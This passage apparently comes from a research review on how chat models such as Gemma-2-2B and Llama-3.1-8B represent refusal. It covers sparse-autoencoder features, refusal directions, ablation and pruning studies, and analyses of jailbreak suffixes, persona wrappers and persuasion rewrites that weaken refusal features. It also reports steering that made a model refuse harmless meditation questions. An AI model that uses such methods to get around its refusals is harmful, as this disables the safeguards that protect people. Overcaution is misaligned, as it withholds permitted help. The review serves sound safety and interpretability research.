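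The method was much less reliable for whole attention heads. On the five most influential heads, Zhang and Wang found average errors of 7% to 52% of the range of true effects in Gemma-2-2B, depending on the task, and 20% to 53% in Llama-3.1-8B. Most of the error arose because later layers respond nonlinearly, they found. For their SAE test, they had GPT-2 supply the right name in a sentence, while Marks and colleagues used verb agreement. In both tasks the next token alone determines the answer, whereas refusal develops over a whole reply.

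### From a million features to twenty

In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) combined attribution patching with the refusal direction. They studied the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, using residual-stream SAEs from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope trained on the base models.

They first computed a refusal direction by difference-in-means, from layer 15 in Gemma and layer 11 in Llama. At each layer, they shortlisted the ten features whose decoder vectors had the highest cosine similarity to this direction. This gave 260 candidates across Gemma's 26 layers and 320 across Llama's 32.

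Yeo and colleagues then ranked the candidate features by attribution patching, using integrated gradients over ten steps. They averaged each feature's estimated effects over the tokens of the prompt, a choice that later work criticised, and kept the top twenty features. They could do this for a single prompt, or average again over many prompts to get one set for a whole dataset.

The ranking requires a reference run in which the model complies. This run would normally use a harmless prompt of the same length, so that the tokens match, but few harmful requests have such a counterpart. Yeo and colleagues instead ran the harmful prompt again with the refusal direction removed. This steered run supplied the reference strengths, and its first reply token was the compliant token in m.

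The researchers multiplied the strengths of the twenty features by a negative number to test whether the model would then answer harmful requests. They used 100 requests from each of three benchmarks and judged the replies with the HarmBench classifier. They preferred this classifier to phrase matching and to Llama Guard, a safety classifier that often marked nonsensical replies as unsafe.

The combined method made both models comply more often. In Gemma, pushing the features down harder raised the jailbreak score from 29 to 75, but it fell to 70 at the strongest setting. Accuracy on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, fell from 73% to 69% over the same range.

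At the settings chosen for the main tests, the feature edits did limited damage to reasoning. On the mathematics test GSM8K, Gemma's score fell from 62.2% to 60.1%, while Llama's rose from 83.7% to 84.2%. But on two other measures, the edits harmed Llama more than dense steering, which removes one dense direction. Llama's ARC score fell from 81.7% to 77.6% with the feature edits and to 81.1% with dense steering. Its loss on its own ordinary replies, a measure of prediction error, rose from 0.145 to 0.224 with the feature edits and to 0.150 with dense steering.

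Yeo and colleagues selected a separate set of features for each prompt and tested it on that same prompt, because they wanted to understand refusal rather than build a general tool. These tests therefore measure how well the method explains the refusals used to select the features. A set selected for one prompt might not work on others.

### Why neither step was enough alone

Yeo and colleagues also tried attribution patching without the shortlist, and it mostly did poorly. In Gemma, the top features often concerned creativity or programming syntax. The cause was probably the measure m, which depends only on the first token of the reply. A feature may change whether the reply opens with "I" or another word, for example by changing the reply's format, without influencing whether the model goes on to help.

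Selecting features only by their similarity to the refusal direction worked in Llama but not in Gemma. This version took the twenty most similar features from the whole model instead of ten from each layer, and Yeo and colleagues suspect that in Gemma it favoured features close to the layer that supplied the direction. Similarity also doesn't measure whether a feature is active on the prompt. Multiplying the strength of an inactive feature does nothing, even if its decoder vector lies close to the refusal direction.

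A third method skipped both steps and picked the features whose activity differed most between harmful and harmless prompts. It often picked irrelevant features, and editing them cut Gemma's GSM8K score from 62.2% to 23.2%. Much of the difference between two sets of prompts is in vocabulary that the model also uses for other tasks.

The shortlist thus excludes features that only affect the opening word, and attribution excludes those with no effect on this prompt. However, the comparison doesn't show exactly how much the ranking adds, because the similarity-only method also didn't use the rule of ten features per layer.

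### Shared features and category-specific features

A list of twenty features could contain both causes of refusal and parts of refusal itself. Yeo and colleagues separated the two by comparing categories of harm. From a dataset with 11 categories, they took the seven in which the model refused more than 80% of requests, and found the top twenty features for each.

Seven features appeared in all seven lists in Gemma, and ten did in Llama. Yeo and colleagues called these refusal features and treated the rest of each list, 13 features in Gemma and ten in Llama, as harm features for that list's category. Automatic labels partly fit this reading, since several of the refusal features have labels about caution or the need for approval.

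They then reduced the strength of one group of features while holding the other at its original strengths. Reducing the shared features produced many more harmful replies than reducing the category-specific ones, even when those matched the request's category. In Llama, reducing only the category-specific features had little effect. This result fits a chain in which many kinds of harmful content activate a common set of refusal features. Reducing that set would weaken refusal across all categories, because it acts on features that stay active when only one category's features are reduced.

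However, a shared feature isn't necessarily about refusal. The labels in Joad and colleagues' later study suggest that a feature for harmfulness in general would also appear in every list, and this method would count it as a refusal feature. The other group is also mixed, since some of its features appear in several categories and have labels such as violence, legal terminology or consequences. Yeo and colleagues suggest there could be further steps between harm and refusal.

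### From harm features to refusal features

If harm features activate refusal features, pushing down the first group should weaken the second. Yeo and colleagues measured the refusal features at the post-instruction tokens, where these features are most active, and defined

suppression rate = (strength before the edit − strength after it) / strength before it

Pushing down the harm features weakened the refusal features by about half, with an average suppression rate of 0.48 in Gemma and 0.51 in Llama. Pushing down random sets of features gave rates of 0.05 and 0.19. The probability of the opening token "I" fell by 0.71 in Gemma and 0.37 in Llama, compared with 0.06 and 0.04 for the random sets.

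The random sets were 100 times as large as the sets of harm features, but they were a weaker control than their size suggests. The edit multiplies each feature's strength, so it leaves inactive features at zero. If 50 of Llama's 32,768 features per layer are active at a token, a random set of 1,000 will contain only one or two of them on average. The harm features, by contrast, had been selected for their effect on these prompts. A closer control would use features that are as active and as similar to the refusal direction as the harm features, but that rank low on attribution.

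Part of the suppression may also have a simpler explanation. The harm features came from the same shortlist as the refusal features, so their decoder vectors also point partly along the refusal direction. The average cosine similarity with that direction was 0.19 for harm features and 0.23 for refusal features, while two random vectors with as many dimensions as Llama's typically have a similarity of about 0.02 in magnitude. Giving a harm feature a negative strength therefore subtracts some of the refusal direction from the residual stream. This subtraction may weaken later refusal features directly, even if no layer in between has converted harm into refusal.

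The experiment is evidence that the harm features influence the refusal features, but it doesn't show how much of that influence passes through further computation. This could be tested by removing the part of each harm feature's decoder vector that lies along the refusal direction, then repeating the edit with what remains.

### Refusal features under jailbreaks

Yeo and colleagues next looked at how both groups of features change when a jailbreak succeeds. They took paraphrased harmful requests from the synthetic dataset WildJailbreak. These requests succeeded about 70% of the time on both models. GPT-4o rewrote each one to make its harmful purpose plain. Gemma refused only 38% of the plain versions and Llama only 42%, and the analysis covers only the refused ones. The table gives the share of feature strength lost from the plain request to the paraphrase.

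| Fall in strength | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal features, successful jailbreaks | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| Refusal features, failed jailbreaks | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Harm features, successful jailbreaks | 0.49 | 0.10 |
| Harm features, failed jailbreaks | 0.30 | 0.05 |

In both models, refusal feature activations fell about four times as much under successful jailbreaks as under failed ones. In Llama, harm feature activations hardly changed, which suggests that the jailbreak acts after the model has represented the harmful content. In Gemma, they fell by about half. Yeo and colleagues attribute this fall mainly to the final post-instruction tokens, so harm features may also influence refusal directly there.

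The comparison does not test whether the fall in refusal features caused the compliance. In each successful pair, the model refused one prompt and answered the other, whereas in each failed pair it refused both. Any internal quantity that tracks refusal would therefore fall more in the successful pairs. Showing cause would require restoring the refusal features' strengths during a successful jailbreak and seeing the model refuse again.

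A second experiment added suffixes to unchanged harmful requests. Yeo and colleagues found that computer-optimised suffixes like those Arditi and colleagues had used did not work on either model, so they used readable ones, such as suffixes that present the request as fiction or satire. The full suffix suppressed the refusal features by 0.72 in Gemma and 0.35 in Llama. Suppressing the harm features on the same prompts reduced the refusal features by 0.50 in Gemma and 0.49 in Llama.

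The location of the suppression is more certain for suffixes than for paraphrases. A suffix comes after the request, so it does not change the harm features active on the harmful words. The suppression must therefore arise in the suffix or the post-instruction tokens.

Yeo and colleagues also measured suppression word by word. In a Gemma example, suppression jumped at a word marking the request as fiction, and from that point pushing down the harm features had little additional effect. The suffix and pushing down the features therefore seem to interfere with the same signal. The pattern is less clear in Llama, where the words with the largest jumps made less sense.

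### A probe that predicts the model's behaviour

In their last experiment, Yeo and colleagues trained probes, which are simple classifiers on internal activations, to separate plain harmful prompts from plain harmless ones. One probe used the dense residual stream, and another used only the strengths of the refusal features. They tested both on plain harmful requests and on successful jailbreaks, and counted a jailbreak as correctly classified if the probe labelled it harmless, because the model had treated it as harmless.

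In Gemma, the dense probe correctly classified 85% of plain requests and 52% of jailbreaks, while the refusal-feature probe correctly classified 88% and 85%. In Llama, the dense probe correctly classified 97% of plain requests but only 3% of jailbreaks, compared with 83% and 66% for the refusal-feature probe. Yeo and colleagues conclude that refusal features give a clearer signal than dense activations on unfamiliar attacks.

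That is true for predicting whether the model will comply, but the ranking reverses for detecting harmful requests, because a detector should label these prompts harmful. In Gemma, the refusal-feature probe would miss 85% of the successful jailbreaks and the dense probe would miss 52%. In Llama, the dense probe would catch 97%. These detections count as errors when predicting compliance, but they are evidence that the residual stream still separates these prompts from harmless ones after the refusal features have weakened.

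### How much the shortlist decides in advance

Yeo and colleagues use the refusal direction to shortlist features, to create the steered run that supplies the reference strengths, and, through that run, to set the compliant token in m. In Llama, attribution patching assesses 320 of about a million features, and all 320 resemble the direction that researchers already knew could control refusal.

The main test also favours such features. Twenty decoder vectors that each have a cosine similarity of 0.2 to the refusal direction, and are otherwise perpendicular to one another, add up to a vector with a similarity of

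(20 × 0.2) / √((20 × 0.2)² + 20 × (1 − 0.2²)) ≈ 0.67

Steering all twenty features negatively by equal amounts would therefore push strongly against the refusal direction. The actual amounts differ and are applied at several layers, so the figure is only a guide. Still, it shows that a set of features, each only modestly similar to the refusal direction, can reproduce much of the effect of dense steering, whether or not each feature has a separate role.

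Multiplying a feature's strength by a negative number also differs from ablation, which sets the strength to zero. A feature of strength 1.5 might end up at −1.5 or lower. SAE feature strengths are always zero or positive without the edit, so the model never produces these negative values itself. The rise in harmful replies shows that refusal is sensitive to these decoder vectors, but it is weak evidence that the features were necessary for refusal at their natural strengths.

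The circularity matters most for claims about what is missing. If a feature influences refusal only after later layers convert it, its decoder vector could be perpendicular to the refusal direction, and the shortlist would miss it. Lee and colleagues used a gradient without this filter and found features for scams and infectious disease at layer 5, ten layers before the refusal direction they used. Yeo and colleagues acknowledge that their shortlist depends on how good the refusal direction is, and that it may not suit requests where refusal is especially hard to remove.

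Taking the refusal direction from a single layer also limits what the method can show about where refusal happens. Most of the features it selected in Gemma came from layers 12 to 16, around the layer that supplied the direction. Every layer contributed ten candidates, so features from other layers could have been selected. But even the ten best matches at a distant layer may be poor, because a model can represent the same information along different directions at different depths. The cluster around layer 15 could therefore reflect either where refusal happens or which layer the direction came from.

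The SAEs may also have missed part of Gemma's refusal direction. When Yeo and colleagues passed the direction through base-model SAEs, the reconstruction had a cosine similarity of 0.86 to the original. Further training the SAEs on chat data raised the similarity to 0.98.

These objections weaken some findings more than others. The difference between successful and failed jailbreaks was measured from natural strengths, without any negative push. The shared and category-specific features come from the same shortlist, so similarity to the refusal direction cannot easily explain why one group has so much more effect. The claim that the two groups form separate stages is less secure because their similarities are so close.

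### Separating harm from refusal by token position

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, drew a similar distinction without SAEs or a shortlist. They compared two positions in the prompt, the last instruction token and the last post-instruction token. By either position, the model has processed the whole request. They chose these positions because chat models often stop refusing harmful requests when the post-instruction tokens are missing. Yeo and colleagues also saw this, but attributed it to the unfamiliar prompt format.

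Zhao and colleagues compared two sets of cases in chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2. In the usual cases, the model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones. In the unusual cases, it accepts harmful requests or refuses harmless ones. They used the usual cases to define two clusters of activations, then checked which cluster the unusual cases were closer to.

At the last instruction token, activations grouped by whether the request was harmful, even when the model accepted a harmful request or refused a harmless one. At the last post-instruction token, they grouped instead by whether the model went on to refuse. The difference between the centres of the harmful and harmless clusters at the last instruction token gives a harmfulness direction. Zhao and colleagues report that in Llama 2, its cosine similarity to the refusal direction is only about 0.1.

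Steering along either direction makes the models refuse harmless requests, so these refusals alone cannot show that the two directions differ in meaning. Zhao and colleagues therefore appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, which reverses the usual replies: the answer is "Certainly" for a harmful request and "No" for a harmless one. Steering towards refusal should then favour "No", while steering towards harmfulness should favour "Certainly".

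Given a harmless request, the models normally answered "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The first result is more informative because a direction that only produced refusals would not make the model say "Certainly". The second is weaker evidence because "No" is both the correct answer and a word of refusal.

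A reader of Zhao and colleagues' summary made the related point that answering "No" to a question is not a real refusal, which would mean declining to answer. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may be shallow and mainly elicit the tokens that models have learned to use when refusing. If so, the direction is close to the model's output, and a feature that resembles it could be tied to the wording of a refusal as much as to the decision to refuse.

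Zhao and colleagues found that jailbreaks moved activations away from the refusal cluster overall, but that with some types of attack the activations at the last instruction token stayed strongly on the harmful side. This agrees with Yeo and colleagues' result for Llama, where refusal features fell and harm features barely did. But the pattern doesn't hold for every attack. *HARC* (2026), which trains models to keep the harmfulness and refusal directions coupled, reports that jailbreaks suppress both before the reply begins.

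Zhao and colleagues used the harmfulness signal to build a classifier for Qwen2 that recognised 75% of jailbreaks that rely on persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. The signal changed little when they fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests. They also found that harmfulness directions vary more between categories of risk than refusal directions do, which resembles the category-specific and shared features reported by Yeo and colleagues.

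*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) tested the separation of harm from refusal on 12 small Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, including some whose weights had been edited to remove the refusal direction. A direction fitted to 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one about 98% of the time. Removing the refusal direction from the weights changed this figure by no more than 0.3 percentage points. The models therefore do not need the refusal direction to recognize harmful requests, at least for plainly worded English prompts.

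The same study makes the low similarity between the harm and refusal directions harder to interpret. Llorente-Saguer computed one direction from the largest activation values across the prompt's tokens and another from the last post-instruction token, using the same layer and the same harmful and harmless prompts. These two directions were about 73° apart, a cosine similarity of roughly 0.3, yet each separated harmful from harmless prompts well when applied to the other kind of activation. Computing directions from the same prompts in different ways can therefore produce very different results. A small cosine between a harm direction and a refusal direction does not by itself show that they represent two concepts. The unusual prompts and the reversed question provide stronger evidence for separating them.

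## Late 2025: pruned feature sets and features that take over for one another

Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, returned to the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B to look for the smallest set of features whose ablation turns the refusal of a given harmful request into an answer. A ranking of features cannot identify such a set. Ablation tests whether refusal needs a feature better than the negative strengths in Yeo's earlier study, because zero is an ordinary value for any feature. Many of the features that passed this test were already inactive before ablation.

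### Building a set and pruning it

The search began, like Yeo's, with the refusal direction. At each layer, Prakash and colleagues took the features whose decoder vectors were most similar to it and added more until ablating all of them made the model comply, as judged by the HarmBench classifier. They left out the two earliest layers, where most features concern grammar and ablation made the replies incoherent.

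A list that works may contain many features that do nothing. Testing every possible subset is out of the question, since a list of only 100 features has about 10³⁰ of them. The second stage therefore prunes the list in small random blocks and, instead of generating a reply each time, checks the probability that the reply would begin with "I". Write P(A) for that probability when the features in set A are ablated. Let C be the candidate pool, K the features accepted so far and V the next block. The score for the block is

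Δ = |P(C without K) − P(C without K and V)| / P(C without K)

Both runs ablate what remains of the pool, but the second run puts V back. If putting V back raises the probability of "I" from 0.10 to 0.40, Δ is 3 and the block is clearly relevant. If the probability rises only to 0.101, Δ is 0.01. Blocks whose Δ exceeds a cut-off join K, and the others leave the pool. Prakash and colleagues repeated the pruning in three random orders and kept the features that survived all three.

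The search adds or removes each block of features as a whole, so it can keep a feature with no effect because that feature shares a block with one that matters. Repeating the search in different orders removes some of these features, though probably not all.

Using the first word as the measure also favours features that affect that word. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) breaks a small model's refusal direction into features and finds that only one of them produces the opening word, and that this feature accounts for the direction's causal effect. An apologetic feature was active on 97% of refusals, but increasing its activation never produced an apologetic opening. Pruning by the first word would keep the feature that produces the opening word and probably discard the apologetic one, regardless of what the apologetic one does later in the reply.

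### Few features in Llama, thousands in Gemma

The table gives the results for 861 harmful requests. The last two rows come from a third stage, which adds features that may work jointly with those already found.

| | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Requests answered with no ablation | 0.5% | 8% |
| Answered after ablating the pruned sets | 33% | 70% |
| Distinct features in the pruned sets | 2,538 | 110 |
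| Of these, inactive on the prompts concerned | 1,656 | 77 |
| Answered when the inactive features were left out | 12% | 43% |
| Answered after the third stage | 31% | 57% |
| Distinct features after the third stage | 2,702 | 556 |

As a control, Prakash and colleagues ablated the same number of randomly chosen features that were active on the same prompt. This produced no harmful answers in Llama and five in Gemma. The control is stronger than Yeo's, whose random features were mostly inactive, and it makes general disruption an unlikely explanation for the results. It's still possible that ablating any active features equally similar to the refusal direction would have worked as well.

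The two counts partly reflect the length of the candidate lists, so they don't establish that refusal is compact in Llama and diffuse in Gemma. Longer lists made Llama's replies degenerate, so the search there stayed at ten candidates per layer, while Gemma's lists could be up to twenty times as long. The Llama features that Prakash and colleagues give as examples come from 11 layers. Ten candidates from each would make 110, the number of distinct features left after pruning. If the candidates came only from those layers, every one of them survived pruning for at least one prompt. Both totals combine the sets for all prompts, and the set for a single prompt can be much smaller.

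Ablating the features also made the models worse at predicting ordinary text, especially Llama. On a sample from the Pile, a large collection of general text, Llama's prediction loss rose from 2.46 to 3.35, while removing the refusal direction left it at 2.46. An increase of 0.89 means that Llama was as uncertain as if it were choosing among about 2.4 times as many equally likely next tokens. Gemma's loss rose only from 3.40 to 3.55. At least some of Llama's "critical" features must have functions that are largely unrelated to refusal.

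Prakash and colleagues also retested the activity-based selection that O'Brien and colleagues had used. They ablated the features active on at least a given number of tokens in each prompt, and varied that number. At best, Gemma answered 10% of the requests and Llama answered 7%, which is no more than Llama answered without ablation.

This tests only the first half of the earlier method, which was meant to find features that could raise refusal. In the retest, a feature's activity was also a poor guide to whether refusal depends on it.

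### Critical features that were inactive

Prakash and colleagues found that about two thirds of the features in the pruned sets were inactive on the prompts for which they seemed critical. Ablating an inactive feature changes nothing by itself, but these features mattered when ablated together with the active ones. When the researchers ablated only the active features, the number of requests that Llama answered fell from about 600 to 372, and the number for Gemma from about 280 to 103.

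The inactive features must therefore have become active during the ablation. Removing some features at an early layer changes the residual stream that later layers receive, and features there that had been at zero can become active and sustain the refusal. The refusal stops only if the ablation also covers these later features.

In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave the model 1,209 prompts that required it to recall a fact, and replaced one attention layer's output with its output on a different prompt. A later attention layer often then contributed more to the answer. Some later MLPs, which normally lower the score of the most likely token, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two responses together made up for about 70% of the drop in that score. They left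 open whether features do the same, and the inactive features in the refusal sets suggest that they do.

Self-repair is less orderly than the hydra comparison implies. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads from several models and found that the repair was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, sometimes overshooting. Possibly 30% of it came from the model's normalisation step, which rescales the residual stream before the output. Removing a component reduces the stream's magnitude, so the rescaling amplifies everything that remains, even if no other component takes over.

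Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) go further in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, disputing that backup components switch on at all. In four chat models, they found one or two neurons that carried about half of the model's judgement on whether a statement was true. They weakened that signal in steps and measured how 81 later components responded. If a backup activated only when the signal failed, its response should stay flat and then jump. Instead, 68 of the 81 responded roughly in proportion to the change, and most of those had already been counteracting the signal in the intact model, an opposition that ended when the signal was removed. The experiment covers one task with a single-word answer, so the result may not apply to refusal.

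An SAE could easily make such a gradual response look like a switch. Suppose a feature has a threshold of 1.0 and its input rises from 0.9 to 1.1 after an ablation. The feature's activation jumps from 0 to 1.1, although the residual stream has hardly changed. The Llama SAEs do avoid one other artefact. In a pure TopK SAE, a feature could become active simply because a stronger one had dropped out of the top K. He and colleagues converted their SAEs to fixed thresholds after training, so whether a feature is active doesn't depend on how it ranks against the others.

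### Why testing one feature at a time misses both

A hypothetical model has two features, A at an early layer and B at a later one. It refuses if their strengths add up to more than 1. On a harmful request, A has strength 2, and B's strength is 2 minus A's.

| Ablated | Strength of A | Strength of B | Sum | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 0 | 2 | Refusal |
| A | 0 | 2 | 2 | Refusal |
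| B | 2 | 0 | 2 | Refusal |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 | Answer |

Ablating either A or B alone changes nothing, so testing features one at a time misses both. Attribution patching, which multiplies each feature's change in activation by a slope, has the same problem. A small decrease in A raises B by the same amount, so the slope for A is zero. If B is inactive in both the original and reference runs, its activation doesn't change, so its estimated effect is also zero.

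Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe this arrangement as an OR gate, because either part is enough. They point out that an experiment in the opposite direction finds both parts. When A and B are both removed, putting back either one restores the refusal. The pruning stage also starts with the whole pool ablated, so it can find features that are inactive in a normal run.

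The search can still lose one of the pair. Once a block has passed the test, it stays in place while the search tests the next blocks. If A and B are in different blocks and A goes back first, the refusal returns and A joins the set. Putting B back then makes no difference, so B leaves the pool. In another random order, the search would keep B and lose A. Keeping only the features that survive all three orders therefore tends to remove interchangeable pairs, and the number of features that can stand in for one another may be higher than reported.

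Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, analysed the same problem for methods that start from the intact model. Greedy removal recovers only one component of an OR gate, because removing the first has no visible effect and the second then looks essential. Gradient-based estimates, which never remove anything, recover neither. Yeo's attribution-based ranking is gradient-based, so a feature's absence from the top twenty is weak evidence that refusal doesn't depend on that feature.

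### Looking for pairs

For the third stage, Prakash and colleagues used a factorization machine, a type of model common in recommender systems. It predicts an outcome y from the feature strengths x₁, x₂ and so on:

ŷ = w₀ + Σᵢ wᵢ xᵢ + Σᵢ Σⱼ₍ⱼ﹥ᵢ₎ ⟨vᵢ, vⱼ⟩ xᵢ xⱼ

Without the last term, this is a linear model in which each feature adds a fixed amount per unit of strength. The last term adds a correction for each pair of features that applies only when both are active, so the effect of one feature can depend on another.

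A linear model can't represent an OR gate. Suppose two features each have a strength of 0 or 1 and a weight of 1. The linear prediction is 1 if one feature is active and 2 if both are. Adding a pair weight of −1 lowers the prediction for both to 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so a second active feature adds nothing.

Learning a separate weight for each pair would take too much data, because 1,000 features form 499,500 pairs. The factorization machine instead learns a vector vᵢ of 20 numbers for each feature, or 20,000 numbers in total, and computes each pair's weight as the inner product of its two features' vectors.

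Prakash and colleagues trained the classifier on 521 harmful requests and 521 ordinary instructions, using the feature strengths at the last four tokens of each prompt. It distinguished the two kinds of prompt with 98% accuracy. They then ablated the pruned set together with the features whose vectors were most similar to those in the set. When they left out inactive features, ablating the additional features raised the share of answered requests from 43% to 57% in Llama and from 12% to 31% in Gemma.

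The added features evidently matter, but the machine is not well suited to finding backups. It learned which combinations of features indicate a harmful prompt in normal runs. A feature that switches on only after an ablation has a strength of zero in those runs, so its pair terms are zero too. Ranking features by vector similarity is also a problem, because the pair weight in the OR example is negative. The two vectors must therefore point in largely opposite directions, and a search for similar vectors would put the second feature near the bottom of its list.

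For comparison, the researchers trained a linear probe on the same strengths and ablated the features with the largest weights. Llama then answered only 101 requests, which they take as evidence that refusal features interact nonlinearly. However, they had also used the factorization machine to look for features related to a set already shown to matter, and the probe had no such starting point.

The two models again behaved differently. Ablating only the newly added features was enough for 330 of 372 prompts in Llama, but for just eight in Gemma. In Llama, it also weakened the still-active features from the pruned set by 81% on average, so the two groups seem to belong to the same chain. In Gemma, it hardly affected the pruned set's features.

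### Activity at the first token

After the ablation, 74% of Llama's previously inactive features became active on system tokens, and about 97% of those did so on the first token, which marks the beginning of the text. Gemma's became active on a wider range of tokens, but the first token still had the most activity, at 16%.

The first token, like the other system tokens, has the same vector whether the user asks for something harmful or for a recipe, so any change there must come from ablating features at that token or before the request. Ablating the same features would switch on the same replacements there whatever the user asks. These replacements can influence the refusal because later tokens attend to the first one, but they can't be responding to the harm in the request.

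They may instead do something closer to setting a general baseline. Many models direct a large share of their attention to the first token. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey of this behaviour, reports that the information other tokens receive from such positions is almost identical across inputs, so it acts like a constant added everywhere. Changing that constant could shift the model towards or away from refusal without affecting anything specific to the prompt.

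SAE readings at this position are also unreliable. Lieberum et al. and He et al. both excluded the first token when training the SAEs used here. Activations there are very unusual. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that Llama's extreme values are concentrated at the first token, and that the features representing them rarely reappear when the SAE is retrained. A feature label based on ordinary tokens may therefore not describe what the feature represents at the first token.

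Prakash and colleagues tested these features by raising them at the first token of harmless requests. This pushed Gemma, at least, towards refusal. It warned that meditation was potentially harmful, and when they raised the features further, it declined to discuss the subject. Llama mostly produced broken text with the word "no" in it.

### Labels that don't match the effects

The automatic labels give little evidence that the pruned sets consist of safety features. Of Llama's 110 features, 22 have labels about punctuation, seven about harm, violence or safety, seven about sexual themes, and four about programming. More than half fit no group. A keyword search of Gemma's labels found 436 features for programming, 182 for legal matters and 76 for harm.

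Prakash and colleagues suggest that these features may represent general grammatical structure, or that the text used to write the labels was too limited. The selection method may also be a reason, since it chose candidates by the direction they write to the residual stream, which the labels don't describe. Pruning may also have kept some features that aren't needed, and others may matter only because of their unusual activity at the first token.

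In a separate check, three people reviewed 70 features, 40 from the search and 30 chosen at random. They saw each feature's label and the passages that activated it most, then assigned it to any of five categories of unsafe request, such as privacy violations or false information, or to none. The majority's choice matched the categories derived from the feature's activity only 13% of the time.

The low figure reflects the activity-based categories as much as the features. A feature counted as belonging to a category if it was active on even one of that category's prompts. By that rule, 15 of the 23 random features that were active at all belonged to all five categories, so people who interpreted the same features more selectively were bound to disagree.

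### What the searched layers leave out

In this study the refusal direction came from layer 16 in Gemma and layer 13 in Llama, and the search for features went no further. It left out the last ten layers in Gemma and more than half of the layers in Llama. The resulting feature sets therefore can't show that refusal depends mainly on early and middle layers.

Swain and Dutta (2026) later found features beyond that point. In *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, they used transcoders, relatives of SAEs that predict an MLP's output from its input, at all 26 layers of the Gemma-2-2B base model. They selected 50 features that were consistently more active on refused prompts than on benign ones, and ablated each. For 47 of them, ablation turned at least one refusal into a harmful answer, and these features ranged from layer 9 to layer 25. In Qwen3-8B, the candidates all came from the last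 seven of 36 layers. The ablations ran from the last prompt token through the end of the reply, so some late features may affect how the model words a refusal more than whether it refuses.

They also tested choosing features by their similarity to the refusal direction. They took ten features from Qwen3-8B and checked which ones lost activity when an attacking model rewrote a refused request into a successful jailbreak. Only one of the five features most similar to the refusal direction lost activity because other features suppressed it, compared with four of the five that ranked highest on the researchers' own measure. Ten features is a small sample, but in this model the suppressed ones tended to point away from the refusal direction, so a search like Prakash's would not cover them.

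Redundancy makes the results hard to interpret even for the layers the search covered. If ablating a feature at layer 6 switches on another at layer 11, the second is critical only in the edited model. Its layer shows where refusal can continue after the ablation, which may not be where the intact model computes refusal. Prakash and colleagues used plain harmful requests as prompts and left the effect of role-play or multi-turn jailbreaks on these features to future work. A jailbreak that lowers one feature's activation may trigger the same replacements as an ablation, or it may suppress the replacements as well.

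## February 2026: comparing a request with and without its jailbreak

Yeo, Prakash and their colleagues used plain harmful requests to choose features that resembled the refusal direction. In February 2026, Assogba and colleagues started from jailbreaks instead, without using the refusal direction. Their method, Context-Conditioned Delta Steering (CC-Delta), compares a model's feature strengths on the words of a harmful request with and without a jailbreak around it. Features that change consistently on those words become candidates for steering.

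Choosing features this way requires only prompts, not model replies or a judge to score them. The comparison therefore also includes jailbreak attempts that fail on the model.

### Selecting and ranking the features

The selection uses only wrapper attacks, which keep the request's wording. The surrounding text can still change how the software splits the first and last words, so the matching step ignores up to three mismatched tokens at the edges. For each feature, Assogba and colleagues average its strength over the matched tokens in each prompt and subtract:

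d = average strength in the plain request − average strength on the same tokens in the jailbreak

A positive d means the feature is weaker inside the jailbreak. Averaging makes long and short requests comparable but hides which word changed.

A first filter drops any feature whose d is nonzero in more than 95% of the pairs. Such a widespread change probably reflects the templates' format, and the results were worse without this filter.

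Assogba and colleagues apply a Wilcoxon signed-rank test to each remaining feature. The test discards the zeros, ranks the other values of d by absolute value, and compares the rank totals of the positive and negative values. If the jailbreak has no consistent effect on a feature, the two totals should be similar. Because the test uses ranks, a few very large shifts can't dominate the result. They test for falls and rises separately.

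They also need to correct for the number of tests. The smallest SAE in the study has about 65,000 features, so a 5% threshold would pass more than 3,000 of them by chance even if jailbreaks changed nothing. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that satisfies

p(k) ≤ 0.05 × k / m

and accepts the features up to that point. This aims to keep false discoveries to about 5% of the accepted features, rather than 5% of all the features tested.

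Finally, the accepted features are ranked by

score = |median of d| / (standard deviation of d + ε)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose one feature shifts by 2, 3, 2, 4 and 3 in five pairs. Its median is 3 and its standard deviation is about 0.75, so it scores about 4.0. Another feature shifts by 0, 9, 0, 10 and 1. Its mean shift is larger, at 4 compared with 2.8, but its median is only 1 and its standard deviation is about 4.5, so it scores about 0.2. Ranking by the mean would favour the second feature, which reacts strongly to only two of the prompts.

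Assogba and colleagues steer the model by adding the average shift of each of the highest-ranked features, multiplied by a chosen strength, while the model runs. This partly restores features that the jailbreak weakened. They steer every token except special tokens, such as the markers that open and close a turn, because these are unlike the text the SAEs were trained on.

### Four models and thirteen attacks

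The study covers the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Assogba and colleagues took 808 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT and AdvBench benchmarks, and used half to select features and half for testing. They combined each request with six wrapper attacks and six re-writer attacks, and also used a thirteenth attack, PAIR. Most of the wrappers tell the model to adopt a persona or a special mode. Five of the re-writers use persuasion, such as appeals to authority, and the sixth breaks up sensitive words.

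Five of the six wrappers supplied the 2,020 pairs used to select features. The sixth wrapper, which differed most in structure, and all the re-writers were reserved for testing whether the features would also work on unseen attacks.

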